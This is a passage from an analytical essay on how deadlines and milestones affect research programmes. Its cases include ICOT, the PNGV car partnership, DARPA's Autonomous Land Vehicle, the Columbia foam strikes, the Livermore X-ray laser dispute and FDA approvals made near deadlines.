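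Many of the favorable reviews came from people with a stake in the field. Ehud Shapiro (1992), who attended the evaluation workshop, joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the project. Shapiro belonged to this group too, since his language had influenced KL1. Even so, he concluded that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but not clearly superior. He partly blamed the schedule, because the hardware and software had left little of the ten years for applications. He thought the bigger problem was that ICOT had developed the applications itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

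Warren wished that ICOT had explored another approach, in which the computer works out which parts of an ordinary logic program can run in parallel, so the programmer doesn't have to specify them. His own group was working on this, so he had a stake in the matter. But *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* describes parallel versions of full Prolog, including its built-in search, that came out of Sweden and Texas while ICOT was developing KL1. The Japanese project had encouraged this work abroad but made little use of it at home.

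ICOT's leaders believed in logic programming and would probably have chosen it even without a deadline. The deadline's effect on the hardware is clearer. ICOT had promised a large parallel machine by the early 1990s, so it could not wait for companies to start selling them, which they did at about the time the project ended. Waiting would also have left the researchers with nothing to test their parallel software on. In June 1992, Stickel thought that no more suitable machine for their work was yet available.

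### The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles

On September 29, 1993, President Clinton announced a partnership between the federal government and Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Its best-known goal was a family car that would go up to three times as far on a gallon as comparable 1994 sedans, or about 80 miles. The car also had to match those sedans in size, performance and cost of ownership, and meet federal safety and emissions rules. The partners planned to choose their technologies by the end of 1997, build concept cars by 2000 and have production prototypes by 2004.

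The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the program almost every year, so readers can follow the choice as it happened. Its third report, *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (1997), came out before the selection and compared four ways to power the car.

| Power source | Committee's view in 1997 |
|---|---|
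| Diesel engine | Best understood, but costly and at risk of failing future emission rules |
| Gas turbine | Feasible with enough time and money, but well beyond the program's dates |
| Fuel cell | Very clean and efficient in the long run, but costs had to fall about a hundredfold |
| Stirling engine | Cost, durability and manufacturing still poorly understood |

The committee expected the partners to choose diesel for the concept cars because it was "by far, the best understood and most highly developed" option, though it saw "significant risks" that diesel would not meet the program's goals. It recommended more work on turbines and fuel cells but thought neither could be ready in time. Without a deadline, the committee might have ranked the options quite differently, since it rated the fuel cell's potential for low emissions and high efficiency so highly.

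The partners also had to choose between technologies before their computer models of complete cars were ready. They needed these models to work out, for example, whether a heavier battery would save more fuel than its extra weight would use. The committee found that this work was at least a year behind schedule. The models of ordinary engines were excellent, but the fuel cell model was still generic and simplistic. The partners therefore had the poorest information about the least familiar options, which is another reason an early choice tends to favor familiar technology.

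The committee commended the partners for making their selection on time, according to The Auto Channel (1998). Design News' *Panel proposes widening PNGV to cover SUVs, light trucks* described the chosen concept as an electric car that also had a small diesel engine. The committee doubted that this design would be cheap or clean enough, and suggested lowering the fuel-economy target to 60 miles per gallon. The partners also kept fuel cells on the narrowed list, which WardsAuto compared to a searchlight rather than a laser. Gas turbines and Stirling engines no longer appeared among the program's main areas of work.

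Emission rules then became the main obstacle. Diesel engines burn less fuel than gasoline engines but produce more soot and nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. The National Research Council's fifth review (1999) warned that limits under discussion in California would probably keep diesel cars out of the United States unless engineers found a way to clean the exhaust or regulators relaxed the limits. Engineers had been aiming for 0.04 grams of soot per mile, and a stricter research objective of 0.01 grams would have required further breakthroughs. Gasoline engines with direct fuel injection, the best short-term backup, were much more likely to meet the new limits.

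The Environmental Protection Agency belonged to the partnership while preparing its own stricter national rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles*, the program had no federal budget of its own and relied on the combined research budgets of five agencies. The committee complained that the agencies pursued separate objectives without considering how fuel economy, engine choice and emissions affected one another. Better coordination would have helped, but the partners had chosen their engine for 2004 before anyone knew what emissions that year's rules would allow.

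In 2000 all three companies showed diesel-hybrid concept cars that got roughly 70 to 80 miles per gallon. The engineers had done well by that measure, but the cars were too expensive to sell and diesel still faced the stricter emission rules. Toyota, which was not a member of the program, had started selling the Prius, a gasoline hybrid, in Japan in December 1997, just as the partners were finishing their selection. The version Toyota brought to the United States in 2000 got only about 50 miles per gallon, but it met California's emission rules and people could buy it. The choice of diesel was therefore partly due to the 80-mpg target as well as the date, since a program with a lower target could have used a cleaner engine.

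In January 2002, the Bush administration replaced the partnership with FreedomCAR, a program centered on hydrogen fuel cells that set most of its technical targets for 2010. The partnership never delivered the production prototypes due in 2004. The six extra years let officials focus on a technology that reviewers had said would not be ready in time for the partnership. But the later date did not make fuel cells the right choice. Fuel-cell cars are still rare, while most electric cars run on lithium-ion batteries, which the partnership had picked as its leading battery by 1997.

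The reviews cannot show whether a different date would have been better because, as Access Magazine pointed out in 2001, the committee took the program's goals and schedule as given. It could tell the partners which engine would be ready by 2004, but it did not ask whether 2004 was a sensible target.

### Early commitment and the value of waiting

Defenders of deadlines can reply that an early choice also ends arguments that might otherwise go on for years, as it did when NASA picked its route to the Moon. The car program offers some evidence for this too. In 1999 the National Research Council committee found that the partners had made more progress in the past year than in any year before. It attributed much of this to better cooperation among the technical teams, but also noted that having fewer technologies had let the partners focus their resources.

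This reply is strongest when several options would probably work and nobody expects to learn much that would change their order, so more debate would take time and add little. It is also strong when people can easily reverse the choice. It is weaker when facts that would settle the choice are expected, as the emission rules were in 1997, or when the choice rests on poorly tested predictions, as in the laser-fusion campaign that relied on simulation codes.

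Suppose a program can pursue approach A or approach B. One will produce a result worth 100 and the other a result worth 40, but nobody will know which is which until other researchers publish their findings a year from now. If the odds are even, committing today is worth 70 on average. If the program waits for the findings, it is sure to choose the better approach, so even if a year's delay reduces the result's value by 10, waiting is worth 90. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

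If experts are 90% sure that A is better, committing to A today is worth 94 on average, which beats waiting. In general, waiting is better when the value lost to delay is less than the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the value a wrong choice would lose. That limit is 30 (half of 60) with even odds and 6 (a tenth of 60) with 90% confidence.

The program has two other options. It could start on one approach and switch if the findings favor the other, which might cost 30, including the delay. Or it could work on both for a year and then drop one, which might cost 15 and cause no delay. The last column of the table shows each plan's outcome if the odds are even but the deadline has no slack and the program's backers treat a late result as worthless.

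| Plan | Even odds | 90% sure of A | Even odds, late result worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit today and never switch | 70 | 94 | 70 |
| Commit today, switch if wrong | 85 | 97 | 70 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Work on both, then drop one | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The strict deadline alone turns waiting from the best plan into the worst. It also makes switching pointless, because a program that finds it has chosen wrongly gets 40 for finishing the inferior version on time and nothing for delivering the good one late. Even without a deadline, such a program will rationally keep to its choice once contracts, staff and special equipment push the cost of switching above 60.

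Pursuing two approaches at once is the most reliable way to meet a deadline. Operation Warp Speed could promise a date partly because it backed six vaccines. This requires enough money and people for two serious efforts, and ICOT would have struggled to design a second family of parallel computers alongside the first.

The example also assumes that the findings will arrive whether or not the program does anything. In basic research, people often have to build something to find out whether it works. ICOT's researchers could not have learned by waiting that a theorem prover would run 220 times faster on 256 processors. When a program has to produce the information itself, it will probably learn more from a year of small trials on both approaches than from a year of waiting.

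## How preparing for milestones displaces the research

Even after a program has chosen its direction, its deadlines affect how people spend their time. A team with a demonstration in two months has to divide that time between preparing for it and working on the underlying problem. If preparation repeatedly takes priority, the result is goal displacement, where meeting the milestone replaces the research goal it was meant to serve. One of the best-documented cases is the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving truck of the 1980s, which did well in its formal demonstrations but still lost its funding less than four years after work began.

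The truck was part of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) reconstructed the initiative's history from interviews and internal documents. DARPA commissioned their work but later withdrew its support, and they reached their own conclusions.

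### The dispute over dated applications

The initiative grew out of a proposal by Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. In September 1982 he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years to advance computer chips, computer design and AI. He expected military uses to follow but would not say exactly which ones or when. He liked to compare such research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, because nobody could have asked the explorers to say in advance what they would find.

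DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, supported the idea but did not think he could sell it to Congress in that form. He wanted Kahn to present the program as one that would deliver specific military systems, with target dates and milestones along the way. Kahn was aiming for discoveries and expected to revise his plan as results came in. He and his colleagues thought that Cooper, who had run a NASA center, was treating research as if it were the Apollo program.

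Cooper prevailed. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway rewrite the plan around its applications. Kahn then agreed to supply the missing time lines, on the condition that the document not name an author. The final plan, dated October 1983, promised an application to each of three military services. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a computerized crew member for the cockpit. The Navy would get a battle management system to help commanders plan. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, inspect a target and report back.

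Roland and Shiman believe the program would not have existed without these promises. Basic research benefited too. DARPA's budget for computer vision rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million, according to a history by the Good Science Project, which writes about research funding.

### Setting the milestones

Clinton Kelly, who organized the applications, helped poll experienced vision researchers about a reasonable schedule for the truck. He thought their answers were far too conservative and later said he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a compromise that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard. Kelly had set ambitious milestones because he wanted the truck's needs to pull the research forward.

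*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, by two Army engineers (Leighty and Lane, 1985), lists the demonstrations DARPA had planned. The right-hand column of the table shows what happened, based mostly on Roland and Shiman's account.

| Year | Planned demonstration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | Done in 1985 |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | Similar demonstration in November 1987 |
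| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route the vehicle plans | Some cross-country driving in tests, summer 1987 |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network, using landmarks | Program canceled in April |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles | Not attempted |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h | Not attempted |

DARPA hired Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, to build the truck in August 1984. About a dozen other teams, many at universities, were supposed to provide better vision software, but the first of them got contracts only in January 1985 and the last in 1986. Martin Marietta therefore started before most of the teams whose research it was meant to apply.

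In late 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the one already scheduled. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted something to show during congressional budget hearings. The November demonstration stayed on the schedule, although the Good Science Project describes the first demonstration as having been moved to an earlier date. Martin's engineers therefore had two events to prepare for in their first fifteen months.

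With so little time, the truck's builders bought most of the components ready-made. A color video camera on the roof sent pictures to an image processor, which looked for the edges of the road. The software used these edges to calculate a line of points down the middle, and a second program turned that line into a path for the steering. If a picture seemed unreliable, the second program could use stored data instead. The rules allowed the truck to drive on stored data for up to a quarter of the distance.

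In May 1985 the truck covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 kilometers an hour, and used its vision for 870 of those meters. DARPA said that no autonomous vehicle had ever come within a hundredth of this speed. About 80 military and academic officials watched, according to Lockheed Martin, which Martin Marietta later became part of.

The November course was harder. The truck had to reach 10 kilometers an hour on the straight, take a sharp curve, stop at an intersection, turn around and drive back. This time it could not fall back on stored data when its vision failed. The engineers added a laser scanner that measured distances to the surface ahead, and the truck passed again.

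### What the demonstrations crowded out

These results made the truck look more capable than it was. Its vision software behaved differently from one day to the next. The low fall sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road confused it, as did dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the pavement. The University of Maryland supplied the road-following software, and its first program sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second was fast but assumed that the ground was flat. The third could handle hills but not curves. A fourth solved that problem but ran too slowly on the truck's computers, so Martin postponed it until the second phase of its contract.

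Martin's engineers increasingly worked only on what the next demonstration required. After the first demonstration, they concluded that they had wasted too much time on things that did not help prove the concept. Another contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot. An observer from the consulting firm BDM worried that the schedule was encouraging shortcuts such as the flat-ground program.

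Preparations for the June 1986 demonstration began in December 1985, weeks after the November event. In the final two months, the engineers ran more than 400 tests, including 60 over the entire track. DARPA also added a yearly preview of the technology Martin was preparing, and Kelly invited reporters to watch the truck, which made a public failure more damaging.

Other teams' research suffered most. DARPA had meant the truck for vision researchers to test their ideas on, and in April 1985 Martin presented plans for a "national test bed" with a scientific committee to oversee experiments. But installing another team's untested software took a lot of work and might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Chuck Thorpe, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the program would sacrifice its scientific goals to "engineering and demos". The speed targets also displaced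 research. Researchers could best study some questions, such as how to divide a picture into road and background, on a slow vehicle, but Martin had to neglect these questions to make the truck go faster.

Other problems would have discouraged visitors even if Martin's staff had had more time. Martin's site near Denver was far from most of the universities. Its computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics normally used, and they had no connection to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, until at least late 1987.

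Some contractors also received contradictory instructions. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Dan Shapiro (2008) recalled that two of his company's executives came in while he was writing a route planner. One told him to "make it more AI-like" and the other wanted "a more engineering approach". He wrote that DARPA was having the same argument and eventually settled it in favor of applied work.

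In the demonstrations' favor, the Good Science Project credits the truck with moving vision research out of the laboratory and exposing weaknesses that researchers needed to know about. For example, few people would have discovered the glittering-pebble problem indoors. But finding a weakness is most useful when there is time to develop a general solution, and Martin's schedule rewarded any fix that would work on the next course.

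### How the program ended

In 1987 Martin gave the truck a new engine and chassis, and its computers could now run software from the university teams. That summer, engineers from Hughes, another contractor, used it for what Roland and Shiman describe as the first cross-country drive by an autonomous vehicle on a route it had chosen itself. It drove around gullies, bushes and steep slopes. At the formal demonstration in November it averaged 14 kilometers an hour, four more than required, and steered around plastic trash cans in the road.

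A panel of DARPA officials and researchers met the next day to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". He thought Martin was spending much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for a demonstration, instead of integrating new research. Kanade had a stake, since his university was running a smaller vehicle of its own. Roland and Shiman had no such stake, and they also concluded that the truck had held back the technology it was meant to advance.

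DARPA dropped the milestones and told Martin to maintain the truck as a test bed. Few researchers came, even though they no longer had to compete with demonstrations. Many preferred to take recordings from the truck's sensors back to their own laboratories. Running the test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and the Army, the intended customer, had little interest in robotic combat vehicles. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

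Several things besides the demonstrations contributed to this outcome. A 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit led to deep cuts in DARPA's computing budget. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, thought AI was not yet ready for such projects. Computer vision also proved much harder than Kelly or Martin had expected. In 1991, Carnegie Mellon's researchers still reported that no single system could handle every type of road. The milestones help explain why Martin neglected more general research, but that research might not have produced the promised vehicle by 1990 either.

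### Carnegie Mellon's slower vehicle

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had worried from the start that Martin would be too busy to test his researchers' work, so he paid Carnegie Mellon to study road following on a vehicle of its own. The university's first robot could not carry enough equipment, and in May 1985 the university offered to convert two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the order to one van, the Navlab, which Carnegie Mellon was using for tests by early 1986.

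The Navlab had room for computers and graduate students, so the students could fix a problem where it occurred. In early tests it moved at 10 centimeters a second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin's truck in its first demonstration. DARPA's computing office accepted the slow speed because it wanted a vehicle researchers could use to try risky ideas and fail without attracting attention. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon gave Martin a path planner, an obstacle detector and a large library of image-processing software.

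One of the risky ideas paid off. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, described a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads instead of following programmers' rules. According to the Good Science Project, it worked about as well as the group's hand-built methods. The Strategic Computing plan had largely disregarded neural networks, so anyone working strictly to its milestones would have had little reason to try one. By 1990 the system was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a car with a later system of Pomerleau's steered itself from Washington to San Diego except for about 72 miles, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

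The lack of a demonstration schedule may not explain Carnegie Mellon's success, because the two projects also differed in other ways. Carnegie Mellon already had one of the country's strongest robotics groups, and it had seven more years than Martin, during which computers became much faster. In the 1990s it also received money from a new DARPA program for unmanned vehicles that was built around demonstrations, though this time the Army supported the work. The fairest comparison is therefore from 1985 to 1988, when both teams worked on the same problem for the same agency. In that period Martin produced the more impressive public demonstrations, while Carnegie Mellon developed software that Martin needed and began the research that mattered most later.

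### The Navy's planning system

The Navy's battle management program also had dates and demonstrations, but preparing for them did much less damage. The program included five expert systems (software that applies rules collected from human specialists) for Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The first would track which ships were ready for duty and help staff reassign them when something changed.

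The developers set up their computers in a room near the operations center and fed them the same data the headquarters received, but kept them separate from real operations. Naval officers used successive versions and told the developers what was wrong. The developers installed the first expert system in June 1986 and demonstrated it that August. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff 15 hours.

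The developers had little reason to build something that worked only on the day of the demonstration, because officers would use the same system on the same kind of data the following week. Most of the work that prepared it for the demonstration therefore also made it more useful.

The program still did not deliver everything in its plan. Work on the second expert system began almost a year late, and work on the other three did not start until 1988. Roland and Shiman count two useful expert systems for the Navy by the end of the initiative. The task was also easier than driving, and closer to a delivery goal, because the information about ships arrived as text and numbers and the developers could ask experienced officers how they made their decisions.

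The Pilot's Associate never reached a working cockpit, even though the Air Force was enthusiastic about it and helped to run it. In a March 1988 demonstration, the system handled a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The developers made it faster, but they could not get it to do some essential tasks, such as recognizing certain maneuvers.

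Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, met one of the most ambitious numerical targets in the 1983 plan. By the end of the initiative, they had built a system that understood 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. Like the genome project's price targets, this one was hard to reach without real progress, whereas Martin could pass a test on a known stretch of road without making its vehicle much better at driving elsewhere.

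### A model of divided effort

Sensible, honest engineers could have behaved as Martin's did. The standard explanation in economics comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* is about how to pay people for jobs with several tasks when only some of the tasks are easy to measure. A bonus for a measurable task gives people a reason to work harder at it and to spend less time on everything else. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may drill their students for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity. This helps explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's words, "good, objective output measures are available".

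A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how strong the effect can be. A team has 100 days before a demonstration. If it spends *d* days preparing, its chance of passing is 1 − e^(−*d*/20), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. It spends the remaining days on research, and each of them is worth 1. Passing is worth *B*. The expected value of the whole period is therefore:

*B*(1 − e^(−*d*/20)) + (100 − *d*)

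One more day of preparation adds about (*B*/20)e^(−*d*/20) to the expected value of the demonstration and takes one day away from research. The team should keep preparing until that gain falls to 1, the value of a day of research, which happens when *d* = 20 ln(*B*/20).

| Value of passing (*B*) | Days of preparation | Days of research | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 86 | 50% |
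| 200 | 46 | 54 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 78 | 22 | 98% |

When the value of passing rises from 200 to 1,000, the team gives up 32 more days of research to improve its chances by only eight percentage points. This trade is sensible for a team that must avoid failing in public. Martin was in a similar position because its truck was the showcase of the whole initiative.

Adding demonstrations has a similar effect. Suppose the team has to pass two demonstrations, each worth 200, in the same 100 days, and preparing for one does not help with the other. It will spend 46 days on each and have only 8 left for research.

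The example so far assumes that preparation contributes nothing to research, which was not true of Martin and was even less true of the Navy's developers. Suppose each day of preparation also produces 0.8 days' worth of research. If passing is worth 200, the team should now prepare for 78 days instead of 46. Its chance of passing rises to 98%, and its research is worth 84 instead of 54. A demanding demonstration can therefore take up most of a team's time and do little harm if preparing for it is close to the research itself.

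If preparing for a demonstration is very different from doing the research, a funder can reduce the stakes of any one demonstration or give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended the second approach for jobs in general, putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Ohlander did something similar when he funded Carnegie Mellon separately from Martin.

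But the separate tasks then had to be combined, so DARPA also gave Carnegie Mellon the job of integrating other teams' vision software into a system that Martin could use. Its researchers found that software from other laboratories was hard to integrate and often did not work well outdoors, so they wrote most of what they needed themselves. According to Roland and Shiman, very little of the other teams' research ended up in a working system.

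## What deadlines do to the honesty of reporting

Officials could watch Martin Marietta's truck drive its test courses and see whether it stayed on the road. Outsiders can seldom check a research result this way, so they depend on reports from the people doing the work, who usually have something to lose by admitting that they missed a goal.

A deadline can make these reports less reliable even if nobody lies, though some people do lie about their results. Some people tell their managers the truth, but the managers soften it before passing it on, so the person who makes the decision never hears the bad news. People can also report exactly what they believe after judging the evidence too quickly because the date was near. Punishing liars would solve neither problem.

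### Lying about a near miss

The clearest evidence on lying comes from an experiment with word puzzles. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make English words from seven letters, in each of seven rounds with new letters. They asked 57 students just to do their best, gave 44 a goal of nine words a round, and gave 53 the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they reached it. Nine words was a hard goal, set at the 90th percentile of scores in a pilot study.

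The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their word lists and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so it seemed that nobody could compare the two. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match the papers without learning any names.

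| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Rounds one word short in which students claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal, no payment | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal with payment | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Most students were honest even when they could have taken money without apparent risk. Those who lied mostly did so when they had come close to the goal. Students with a goal who admitted some misses and lied about others averaged 5.0 words in the rounds they reported honestly and 7.5 in the rounds they lied about. In the two groups with goals, students overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, whereas careless counting would have produced mistakes in both directions. Only one student took money for a round that he or she admitted missing, and the amount was one dollar. Students seem to have found it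 easier to misreport a score and collect the payment than to take the payment openly.

The effect of the goal without payment is less certain than the table suggests. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The difference between the unpaid goal group and the do-your-best group would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance under the more common two-sided test. The difference between the two groups with goals was not significant, so the experiment does not show how much the money added. A later study, *Motivated to disengage*, argues that the pursuit of rewards does not fully explain this kind of cheating.

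The experiment also set a numerical target instead of a date, and its participants were students who would never have to defend their answers. The researchers thought that goals might not significantly increase cheating where other people can see the work. A safety team is between these two cases, because its colleagues can see much of what it does, but readers of a public report usually can't check whether a score just above the target was really just below it.

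### Columbia and the foam strikes

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined why NASA had kept flying with a known foam problem, and whether a deadline more than a year away had contributed.

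The deadline was February 19, 2004, when another shuttle was due to launch Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. Planners had set the date in 2001, when it was realistic. By late summer 2002, after delays, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date.

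On October 7, 2002, foam came off the tank of the shuttle Atlantis and gouged the insulation on one of its booster rockets. Analysts who reviewed the launch photographs recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly," which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part of the tank this way. This time, managers instead assigned an "action," a request to find the cause and propose a remedy. It was due December 5, after the next scheduled launch, but the date later slipped past Columbia's flight.

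This choice of category affected what later meetings discussed. NASA's rules did not require the review before Columbia's launch to consider an open action, and the documents for that review do not mention the October foam loss.

Managers had discussed the foam before the flight in between, but with poor information. A briefing slide said that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk," based partly on the incorrect claim that its design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later had NASA review the old images, which showed losses on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

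Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's flight, had attended that earlier review without challenging the argument for flying. While Columbia was in orbit, she wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is." By the board's account, most of her questions about the new foam strike concerned what it meant for the next launch. NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the program's managers declined to get them. Some managers had said they believed the strike was not a safety problem before analysts started work on it.

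Bad news about the schedule did reach the top. In December 2002 program managers showed NASA's administrator a slide that put the most likely launch of Node 2 between March 19 and April 19, 2004, although the official target stayed the same. Typically, over half the slides in their monthly briefings dealt with the days of margin left before the deadline. NASA could therefore see how late it was likely to be, but it had no comparable running measure of the risks it was taking to catch up.

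Senior managers told the board there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. Their employees described considerable pressure, and the board found that the evidence supported the employees. The board was more cautious about the two foam strikes, concluding that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled them.

Habit is a strong competing explanation. Debris had damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had been treating foam as a maintenance problem since about 1990, long before anyone chose the 2004 date. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of things that were never supposed to happen the "normalization of deviance." NASA also had a more immediate deadline, because the flight after Atlantis's had to bring home a space station crew before the crew passed a 180-day limit in orbit. The best evidence for schedule pressure is that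 managers departed from their usual practice in October 2002, when the schedule had hardly any slack. But investigators cannot rerun the accident without the 2004 deadline, so they can't say how much that deadline contributed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an organization can lose a warning without anyone hiding it. Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each level has an 80% chance of passing it on at full strength. It reaches the top 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If schedule pressure reduces each chance to 60%, that falls to 13%. The person at the top can then learn very little from hearing nothing. If the chance of a serious problem was 10% before, silence should lower it only to about 9%.

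### The X-ray laser dispute

A dispute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California shows how information about research can change on its way to decision-makers. In the 1980s the laboratory was developing a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to produce beams of X-rays. The laser was part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to defend the United States against missiles. It had no fixed deadline, so the case is evidence about pressure from money and political attention more than about deadlines.

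Roy Woodruff, who managed weapons work at the Livermore laboratory, accused Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped found it, and Lowell Wood, another scientist there, of giving officials "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). He also said that the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, knew the information was wrong and would not let him correct it.

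GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) examined the letters behind these charges. In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter saying the agreement was only qualitative and critical physics experiments still had to come before engineering. Batzel preferred that he not send it. Teller explained that the test had answered the basic scientific question of whether such a laser could work, so in his view only engineering remained. Batzel thought there was no risk of misunderstanding, because Keyworth was a physicist who had received briefings on the program and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist."

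A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a more powerful design, Super-Excalibur, could potentially shoot down all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles with a single laser the size of an executive desk. The design was mainly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction, which called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it. He pointed out that Teller's letters contained many qualifications, and he objected to Woodruff raising budget requests with Nitze, since these normally went through the Department of Energy. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person, and Woodruff did so for about two hours in February 1985 but left nothing in writing.

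Woodruff's own record complicates his case. Less than a month after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff sent officials a memorandum describing two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Shortly after Teller's 1984 letters, Woodruff began to mention Super-Excalibur's power goal in his presentations. In a draft he circulated inside the laboratory, he warned that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept," but a few days later he wrote more mildly to the Department of Energy that the physics might prove more difficult.

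GAO found that the laboratory's official statements were similar to most of the claims Woodruff had challenged, and that the scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether those claims were accurate. But it used the official statements as its standard and did not determine whether they were correct, so its finding does not rule out that the whole laboratory was too optimistic. Some of Wood's claims in a 1985 briefing to the director of the CIA came from test results that the program's leader believed at the time but Livermore later found to be wrong.

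Two reviewers for the Department of Energy concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as personal ones. The officials who heard Teller and Wood told one of the reviewers that they did not feel misled. Both reviewers had run nuclear weapons laboratories, one of them Livermore. Congressman Fortney Stark called GAO's report biased and asked the agency to retract it, but GAO declined, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

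Woodruff seems to have been closer to the truth about the physics. His successor told GAO in 1988 that the laser still wasn't ready for engineering, and the United States never built the weapon. It is harder to say whether anyone was dishonest, since Teller may have believed everything he wrote. The more useful lesson is that officials could read and circulate Teller's enthusiastic letters, while most of Woodruff's doubts reached them only in conversation, if at all. Livermore's later laser-fusion campaign had outside reviewers who put their doubts in writing.

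### Drug approvals before a deadline

Drug regulators make many similar decisions under deadlines, which researchers can compare. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency promises prompt decisions in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline were more likely to have safety problems later (described in KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American drug label. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% had severe problems, compared with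 3% of the others.

The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the result could depend heavily on which drugs the researchers counted as near the deadline.

Carpenter corrected the study that July and released his data. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

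These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections can change the result considerably. If we treat the two groups as simple random samples, the 10-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. The link probably isn't due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

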